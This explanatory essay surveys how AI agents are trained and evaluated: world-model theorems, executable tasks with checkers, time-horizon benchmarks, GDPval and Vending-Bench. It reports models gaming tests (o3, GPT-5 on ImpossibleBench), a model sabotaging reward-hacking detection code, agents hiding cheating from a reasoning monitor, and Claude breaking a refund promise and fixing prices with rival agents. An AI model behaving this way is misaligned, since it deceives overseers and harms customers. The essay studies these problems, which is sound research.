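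For a drawer that opens on 80 per cent of pulls, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 must encode that probability to within 0.06. If n is 10,001, the margin shrinks to 0.006.

The proof uses bets in which the agent must press a left or a right button, then pull the drawer ten times. If it pressed left, it succeeds when the drawer opens at most k times, and if it pressed right, it succeeds when the drawer opens more than k times. Pressing right succeeds 68 per cent of the time when k = 7, and pressing left succeeds 62 per cent of the time when k = 8. A perfect agent therefore switches from right to left between k = 7 and k = 8, which shows that the drawer opens on roughly three quarters or more of its pulls. More pulls give a more precise estimate.

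The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees them fully, and that the dynamics never change. It also assumes that the agent's choices contain no randomness and that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible changes such as breaking a mug. The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, because they can perform perfectly without encoding any probabilities. An agent can also meet the theorem's standard while knowing very little about rare events.

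In experiments with a random environment of 20 states, the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's standard. But Richens and colleagues could still recover fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later explained why, with a proof that requires only low average regret and also allows for agents that choose partly at random.

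*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, provided δ is less than one half. The extension holds for goals about the true state, which an agent may reach without noticing. In the proof, the agent does well by moving at random after its first choice, because there is no deadline. The result can fail for goals about observations. If every state looks the same, for example, an agent can satisfy every achievable goal about what it sees while knowing nothing about the true state. Cifuentes also warns that the extension might not hold if agents are penalized for taking too long.

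Nayebi asked what an agent must remember if the goals do concern observations. Imagine a robot in front of a closed cupboard. On some days it has seen someone put the mugs away, and there is a 90 per cent chance of finding one inside. On other days it has seen the mugs go into the dishwasher, and the chance is 10 per cent. A robot that remembers can bet correctly 90 per cent of the time. One whose memory does not distinguish the two kinds of day has to bet the same way on both, so it wins 50 per cent of the time on average if they are equally common. Its regret, as a share of the achievable score, is

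1 − 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.44

Low regret therefore requires the robot to remember where the mugs went, but only because its tasks test this. If nobody ever asks for a mug, forgetting does not increase its regret, and the robot may know nothing about the cupboard.

These results don't refute Brooks, because Herbert only had to collect soda cans and so, under the theorem, needed very little knowledge. But they mean that leaving a model out of the design does not remove the need for one. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to pursue many long-term goals in an environment is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. Moving to new homes is harder still. Related work by Richens and Tom Everitt suggests that an agent also needs to know what causes what, which a model that predicts one home well may not capture.

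A robot can still, in some cases, start without knowing how its environment works. In the bet about the drawer, the agent has to press a button before it has ever pulled the drawer. If it could try the drawer first, it would need only the ability to learn from the result. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn on the job wherever nobody can model the environment beforehand. Agents can learn this way only as fast as the environment responds, which for a real drawer means about a second per opening.

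## Executable tasks with automatic checkers, 2021 to 2026

A computer program responds much faster than a physical object such as a drawer, and researchers can run thousands of copies of it at once and reset them at will. In 2021 OpenAI tested Codex, a language model trained on computer code, on 164 short, hand-written programming problems. Each problem had a description in English and a set of tests that ran the model's program and checked its results against the correct ones. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each.

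Tasks have since grown from single functions to whole software systems, but their form has changed little. Barber and Denain, in an early 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe a task as a prompt that states an objective and a grader that determines how far the agent achieved it. The agent usually works in a container, a sealed package of files and programs that runs the same way on any suitable computer. It might hold a company's code, a spreadsheet program or an imitation of a travel website. The grader can be a language model with a rubric, but developers prefer a checker, such as a test suite, where they can write one.

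### From a bug report to passing tests

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, turned 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source projects into executable tasks with automatic checkers. A similar task might be to fix a bakery's ordering software that gets the delivery date wrong for cakes ordered on New Year's Eve.

1. A program starts a container that holds the bakery's code as it stood before anyone fixed the bug.
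2. The agent receives a prompt with the bug report: a cake ordered on 31 December 2025 for the next day shows the delivery date 1 January 2025.
3. The agent searches the code, reads the parts that handle dates and places a trial order to reproduce the mistake.
4. It finds a line that moves on the day and the month but not the year, rewrites it and tries the order again.
5. When the agent stops, the checker runs two groups of tests. "Fail to pass" tests failed on the original code and must pass now, such as the New Year's Eve order. "Pass to pass" tests already passed and must still do so, such as an order in June.
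6. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.

The operating system and the bakery's code determine what each command does, so nobody has to write the dynamics. The start conditions are a folder of files. Most of the remaining work is writing good tests and choosing which bugs to include.

The prompt can be short because the model has already learned from a large amount of text and code. The General Problem Solver needed a table linking every difference to an operator, and McCarthy and Hayes had to state that a person who looks up a telephone number still has a telephone. A coding agent's prompt doesn't have to include the fact that January follows December, or a warning against deleting the order page to remove the wrong date. Pretraining doesn't supply facts that only the bakery knows, such as whether it delivers on New Year's Day. The pass-to-pass tests partly replace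 McCarthy and Hayes's statements about what stays the same, but they cover only behavior that somebody thought to test.

### Tasks that the agent sometimes solves

A valid task can still be useless for training if it is too hard or too easy. Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the failures get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the agent learns nothing.

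The formula in Li and colleagues' survey of environment engineering also divides the differences by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.43 here, giving +1.73 and −0.58. This division doesn't help when all the scores are equal.

If the agent succeeds with probability p at each attempt, the chance that n attempts include at least one success and one failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this is 99 per cent for a task that the agent solves half the time, but only 15 per cent for one it solves 2 per cent of the time. With 64 attempts, the 15 per cent rises to 73 per cent, but this takes eight times as much compute.

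The right difficulty also changes as the agent improves. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments that generate problems at adjustable levels of difficulty, for example by lengthening the list of numbers to sort. Training starts at the lowest level. Whenever the model solves at least 90 per cent of the problems at its current top level, the program adds a harder level, and it eventually drops the easiest ones.

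Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed ranges of difficulty. The model mastered everything in an easy range and stopped learning, while a very wide range left most problems unsuitable at any given moment. In joint training on 256 environments, the top difficulty level after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all these levels but still gave worse results.

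However, difficulty is an incomplete guide to a task's value. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) cites a SWE-smith finding that a bug's difficulty rating predicted whether an agent could fix it but not how much training on it helped.

### What a training task costs

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. Most put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with rare software engineering tasks at $20,000. An imitation website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

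Mechanize, one of the companies in this market, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. A faulty task bought for $200 could therefore waste 12 times its price in computation. The figures are rough because they come from a small group that included people who sell environments, but they help explain why buyers care about quality.

Several interviewees wanted tasks that an agent solves in at least 2 or 3 per cent of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A success rate of zero may mean that the task is impossible, unless a person has solved it without help. One suggestion was to include some tasks with a success rate of zero, since the agent may learn to solve them later in training, and to drop tasks once the agent succeeds in about 70 per cent of its attempts.

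The interviewees worried most about reward hacking and about maintaining quality while producing more tasks. One laboratory researcher complained about useless environments built around buggy copies of websites. A founder said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Demand was growing fastest for office tasks such as filing expenses or updating customer records, and some interviewees thought mathematics was becoming less important because it transferred less well to other skills.

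### Producing tasks automatically

Language models can write tasks much more cheaply than experts, but they can also write impossible tasks and checkers that accept wrong answers. One way to avoid this is to break something that works. As Zhang describes it, SWE-smith changes the code of a working project and keeps the change only if a test that used to pass now fails. This can produce hundreds of bugs from a single project, each with the original code as a known solution and the failed test as a checker.

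The RLVE environments rely on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A program can make a Sudoku puzzle by filling in a grid and erasing some of the numbers. It can also make an integration problem by differentiating a function and giving the model the derivative. The checker can then verify an answer without solving the puzzle or doing the integration.

Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 environments by hand after trying leading models, which produced ambiguous instructions and unreliable checkers and often failed to pose problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify. A set built by SPADE's designer model has since done better than a hand-built set of the same size.

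Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, have a model write a solution plan before it builds the environment. In their example, a manager asks whether metal suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The plan specifies which deliveries count, how to calculate the share that arrived on time and where to find the target. The software then creates the company's records, along with distractions such as an 85 per cent target for something else. It calculates the answer from the finished records rather than from the figures in the plan. In this case, 78 of 96 deliveries were on time, or 81.25 per cent, which is below the real target of 90 per cent.

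A validation step checks for missing information and other equally defensible answers, and the software repairs what it can. For one set of office tasks, repair reduced 350 candidates to 280. Before repair, 57 per cent (about 200) were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that its average score was below 0.3. Afterwards, 39 per cent (109) were. The number of easy tasks rose from 105 to 143, so some tasks had seemed hard only because they were broken. This is good evidence for the repairs, but Noronha and colleagues did little to test whether training on the tasks makes better agents, running only one training experiment on a single small model.

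In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make new versions of existing terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to a computer. They first measure how often the agent solves a task, then choose whether the new version should be harder, easier or merely different, aiming for a success rate of 50 per cent. If the agent solves the original 80 per cent of the time, for instance, they assume a harder version will lower this by 25 points to 55, which is close enough. A model rewrites the instructions, files, reference solution and tests together, and they keep the new task only if its reference solution passes its tests.

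Training on 100 of these environments raised a model's score from 40.0 to 49.2 per cent on one terminal benchmark, and from 73.4 to 77.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. On the terminal benchmark, the best of the simpler recipes that Wu and colleagues tried, also with 100 environments, reached 46.8 per cent, so most of the gain there did not depend on choosing the difficulty so carefully.

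A reference solution that passes the tests proves that the task is possible, but not that the tests would reject a bad solution or accept a good one that works differently.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, collected themes from real online tools and product documents. One agent searched the web for data on each theme, and another wrote tools for using the data. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. They kept a tool if it passed more than half of its tests, which is a low standard, and a task if an agent succeeded in at least two of five attempts. The task filter removes many impossible tasks but also many good ones, since a sound task that the agent solves one time in five has only a 26 per cent chance of being kept.

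As the number of training environments rose from zero to 1,978, the average score in four outside test domains rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent. The starting figure matches that of the original model, before it had imitated 40,000 recordings made by a stronger model, so the environments probably account for only part of the gain. Dong and colleagues then had another agent identify the trained model's weaknesses and write new tasks to target them. On a test involving databases, two rounds of this raised a larger model's score from 29.5 to 36.3 and then 38.1 per cent.

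### More tasks or more kinds of environment

The RLVE experiments give the clearest evidence that training in varied environments helps models with unfamiliar tasks, because Zeng and colleagues tested the models on 50 environments not used in training. Models trained on 256 environments did better on these than models trained on 16, 4 or 1. Even one environment can generate endless problems, so the improvement came from the variety of environments rather than a larger supply of problems.

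They also took a small model that had stopped improving on a collection of 136,000 problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average on six outside benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continuing to train on the old problems instead added only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the value of different kinds of variety. They took the negative logarithm of the success rate as the error and fitted a curve in which the part of the error that more data can remove is proportional to

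D^(−α)

where D is the amount of one kind of data. A larger α means faster improvement. The last column gives the effect of doubling D.

| What the developer adds | α | Fall in removable error |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds, such as other code projects, apps or websites | 0.44 | 26% |
| New tools or rules within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| New tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| More attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |

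He and colleagues tried 21 combinations of model, training method and subject. The exact exponents varied, but in every combination adding environments helped more than adding tasks, and adding tasks helped more than adding repeated attempts. When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. A hundred bugs from a hundred businesses should therefore teach an agent more than a hundred bugs in one bakery's software.

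They also found that results began to get worse when artificial environments outnumbered real ones by about 9 to 1. The limit was 3.4 to 1 for tasks and 1.4 to 1 for recorded attempts.

Smaller comparisons mostly agree. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that tool use improved as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85, though the second increase helped less. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large Chinese model trained on tens of thousands of environments in more than 20 domains.

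However, adding more types of environment doesn't always help. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes experiments with 200 environments that combine text and images. With total computation held constant, adding types sometimes made performance worse, possibly because the model then got less practice on each one.

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean more attempts, more tasks or new worlds. In a May 2026 survey, Li and colleagues distinguish adding scenarios of one kind from adding new kinds of environment, and warn that agents may overfit if environments are too similar. They list the relative value of number and variety as an open question and give no figures on it. The exponents He and colleagues published in October are a first answer, for models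 much smaller than the leading ones.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A test suite checks a program on a sample of cases. If the bakery's tests cover only New Year's Eve 2025, an agent can pass them by adding a special rule for that date, but the bug will return a year later. Barber and Denain heard of agents that searched for a published solution or found the fix in a later version of the project's own files.

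In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happened. OpenAI's model o3 tried to game the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 per cent of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring program in the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference. When METR asked o3 whether the user had wanted this behaviour, its answer was no all ten times, so the gaming was not simply the result of misunderstanding the task.

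Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), altered tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail the tests, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version based on SWE-bench. Some of those passes might be honest attempts to satisfy the tests, since users sometimes do want tests to take precedence over instructions. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought models had become better behaved over the previous year, but reward hacking was still their main concern.

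Checkers also give wrong results when nobody is trying to fool them. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI discarded 68 per cent of them, mainly because the description was too vague or the tests might fail a correct solution. In early 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks in the verified set, chosen because o3 did not solve them reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of those. Some tests required a function name that was not in the prompt, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

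At least 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, are therefore faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Wu and colleagues reported a gain of 3.7 points, which amounts to 18 or 19 tasks, fewer than the number of faulty tasks, so their results on terminal tasks are better evidence.

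Other audits found tests that were too lenient. In 2025 Boxi Yu and colleagues wrote additional tests for SWE-bench and identified 345 incorrect solutions that the original tests had accepted. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues examined τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which the checker inspects a database at the end of each task. In some tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid and the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that did nothing scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks.

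### What flawed checkers teach

A flawed checker gives a misleading score in an evaluation, but in training it can also change how the model behaves elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments they knew were vulnerable. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing checks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

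The experiment made cheating more likely than it would be in ordinary training, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. One remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its bad behavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This suggests that without that instruction, the model had been learning that it was the sort of system that breaks rules, as well as particular tricks.

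The more obvious fix is to improve the checker. Developers add tests, keep them where the agent can't read or change them, and remove later versions of the project from the container. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes many rounds of testing. Hiding the tests greatly reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, but it also removes information that an honest agent could use.

A second model can check the agent's reasoning for signs of cheating. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that this worked much better than monitoring only the agent's actions. But when they penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the agent learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Learned checkers also have weaknesses. Zhang cites one project in which a model that judged code repairs relied more on the agent's style of reasoning than on the repair.

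Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on learning from human comparisons, thinks the problem could become catastrophic. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, the fear is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

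In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations to determine the pace of its effects.

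The evidence on reward hacking supports Christiano's account of what training can teach. It is much weaker support for his three-year timeline, because cheating on a coding test is far easier than taking control from people who are trying to keep it. Kapoor and colleagues' argument gives a reason to doubt that timeline, but it doesn't justify tolerating bad checkers.

### Formal proof

In formal mathematics, a checker can be exact. Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. The agent is given a statement and must prove it. A small program called the kernel checks only whether each step follows from the rules of logic, so it accepts a valid proof however strange or ugly the argument is. A proof about all whole numbers covers every case, whereas the bakery's tests check only a sample.

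Formal proof is unusually good for training. For AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind had a model translate about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the agent can try to prove or disprove. People translated the contest problems by hand, since proving the wrong statement would not have solved the problem.

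The same division of labour applied to the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

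The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, but nobody had to read them all because the checker tested whether each line followed from the earlier ones. The Lean community certified the proof the next day after several independent checks, as it explains in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, later confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version.

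People still had to confirm that the theorem at the end was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains a formal version that says, in effect:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one there and the condition excludes that point. A reader also has to check how the library defines ζ, and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. Lean can list the assumptions, but a person must decide whether they are acceptable.

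A small mistake in the statement could have made the achievement meaningless. Suppose someone had defined the problem using only the infinite sum, and only where it has a finite value. The sum is never zero there, so the claim that all its zeros have a real part of 1/2 would be true only because there are none. Lean would accept a short proof of this, and every step would be correct. Mathematicians could rule out such a mistake because they had agreed for more than a century on how to state the hypothesis, whereas most employers have no such agreed statement of a day's work.

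## Real work and unanswered questions as tests, 2023 to 2026

Evaluators can find out what employers want by collecting tasks from jobs that people already do. SWE-bench did this with bug reports in 2023, and later evaluators gathered legal briefs, building plans, animations and whole freelance projects. Somebody wanted each of these, and often paid for it, so the evaluators had to guess less about what was worth testing. But a legal brief and an animation have little in common, so it is hard to measure them on one scale.

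### Tasks measured in human time

Thórisson's group had tried to build a common scale from the physics of each task. METR used a much simpler measure, the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Researchers wrote most of the tasks, so the real-world data are mainly the timings.

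Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

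Here t is the task's length, and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For a horizon of two hours and a slope of one per doubling, a four-hour task gives log₂ 2 − log₂ 4 = −1, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e), or about 27 per cent.

| Length of task for a person | Agent's chance of success (%) |
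|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 88 |
| 1 hour | 73 |
| 2 hours | 50 |
| 4 hours | 27 |
| 8 hours | 12 |

This agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 46-minute tasks. Real agents are less consistent. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. If it is five times shorter, the slope is about 0.6, and the agent can do only 24-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability.

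Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a task that takes a person two hours in much less time. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

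*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a simple explanation for why success rates fall as tasks get longer: an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. An agent that completes half of two-hour tasks would then complete 25 per cent of four-hour tasks and 6 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. METR's May 2026 report on frontier risks, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises, put the two horizons at about 1.5 and 12 hours, a ratio of one to eight. A constant risk therefore does not fit recent models well, perhaps because there are some tasks an agent cannot do at all.

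### Messy tasks and wide margins

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, whether resources are limited and whether the task is novel. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 factors and none had more than eight, whereas the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have at least nine. The similar rates are therefore encouraging for moderately messy work, but the study did not test the messiest work.

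How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that METR calls "two-hour" therefore takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, but an experienced colleague might finish it in 20 minutes.

With those qualifications, the horizon has grown quickly, from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025), doubling about every 207 days. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the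 horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. By early 2026 METR had few tasks that the best models could not do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the November update added longer tasks.

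In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in the timings, however, could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

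Developers may also train on work that resembles the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one decisive range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas that AI companies deliberately train for. The checkers can also be fooled. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

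*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how researchers at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80 per cent success, the horizons Naam extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may explain part of this gap, because he estimated METR horizons from other test scores. But a factor of 33 is far larger than the errors ErnestScribbler found, so the difference between tidy tasks and daily research probably explains much of the gap.

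### Work judged by professionals and clients

METR's tasks are tidy because they are scored automatically. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses human judges instead. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, chosen for their high total wages and because the work is done mainly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request and any files it needs, and the result might be a legal brief, a slide presentation or a nursing care plan. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

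Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026. Taste affects these figures, since two human judges agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

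Most of the requests were unusually thorough, so the professionals who wrote them had already done some of the work. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result.

The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), tests agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in fields including video animation, product design, architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent of autumn 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of projects. Claude Opus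 4.5 later reached 3.75 per cent.

So in the same autumn, leading systems matched professionals on nearly half of one set of real tasks and failed at almost all of another. The two results are compatible. The freelance projects are longer, and many need video, sound or three-dimensional models, which the agents of 2025 handled badly. GDPval consists mostly of documents, slides and spreadsheets. The standards differ too, because a client rejects a project if one essential part is missing or a file won't open. If a project had four parts and an agent had an independent 48 per cent chance of doing each one well enough, it would finish the whole project only

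0.48⁴ = 5 per cent

of the time.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. More recently, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One small organisation's work is a narrow sample, but its staff knew exactly what they wanted from each task.

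### Running a vending machine

Running a business can test an agent for much longer than a single project. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in rent. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Its score is what the business is worth at the end.

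Each decision in running the business is easy, but staying coherent over a whole run is difficult. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but it made no profit in its worst run. In another run, the agent mistakenly concluded that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing $2 charge to the FBI as a crime.

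In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost after customers asked for them. Newer models with better tools mostly ended the weekly losses.

Profit is an attractive test of success because it comes from dealings with customers and suppliers, so nobody has to write a rubric. But it leaves out most of what an owner expects. In early 2026 Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its balance in a later version of the simulation. The model made about $8,000, a record at the time, but it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it arranged to fix prices with rival agents.

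### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Every test so far has an answer or an example of good work that somebody could leak. A question about the future has neither. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, regularly asks models for the probability of events that have not happened, such as a change in an economic statistic. When the outcome is known, each forecast gets a Brier score:

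(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Exaggerating doesn't help. If the true probability is 70 per cent, an honest forecaster can expect

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

while one who claims to be certain can expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. In October 2025 the best model had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for a group of people with outstanding forecasting records.

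Forecasting measures judgement under uncertainty, which a test with a fixed answer key can't easily do. But luck affects each result, so a fair comparison needs hundreds of questions. Answers about the next decade arrive too late to help anyone choose a model. Question writers must also define each event precisely enough to settle whether it occurred, which excludes vague but important questions, such as whether a reform will make a school better.

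Open research problems don't have a known answer either. *UQ* (2025), by Fan Nie and colleagues, collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered on the Stack Exchange websites. Models proposed answers, other models screened them, and people checked some of those that passed. The best model got 15 per cent of its answers through the screening, and only some of these were correct.

Mathematics is better suited to this kind of test, because a proof can be checked even if nobody has proved the result before. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching, made up only a fifth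 of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

No model could have memorised these proofs, and mathematicians had wanted them for years before anyone thought of using them as a test. This makes the count some of the best evidence that AI systems can do original work. It is less useful for measuring how capable those systems are. When a model fails to prove a conjecture, the model may be too weak, or the conjecture may be false or impossible to settle. The count leaves out how many attempts failed and how much the mathematicians helped. A famous problem is not necessarily harder than an obscure one, and each can be used only once. The count also doesn't show whether AI can choose a problem worth solving, since mathematicians had already chosen these.

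### What a score is evidence of

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the definitions they found for the tested abilities, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", were contested. About a quarter of the benchmarks used tasks chosen partly for convenience, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models.

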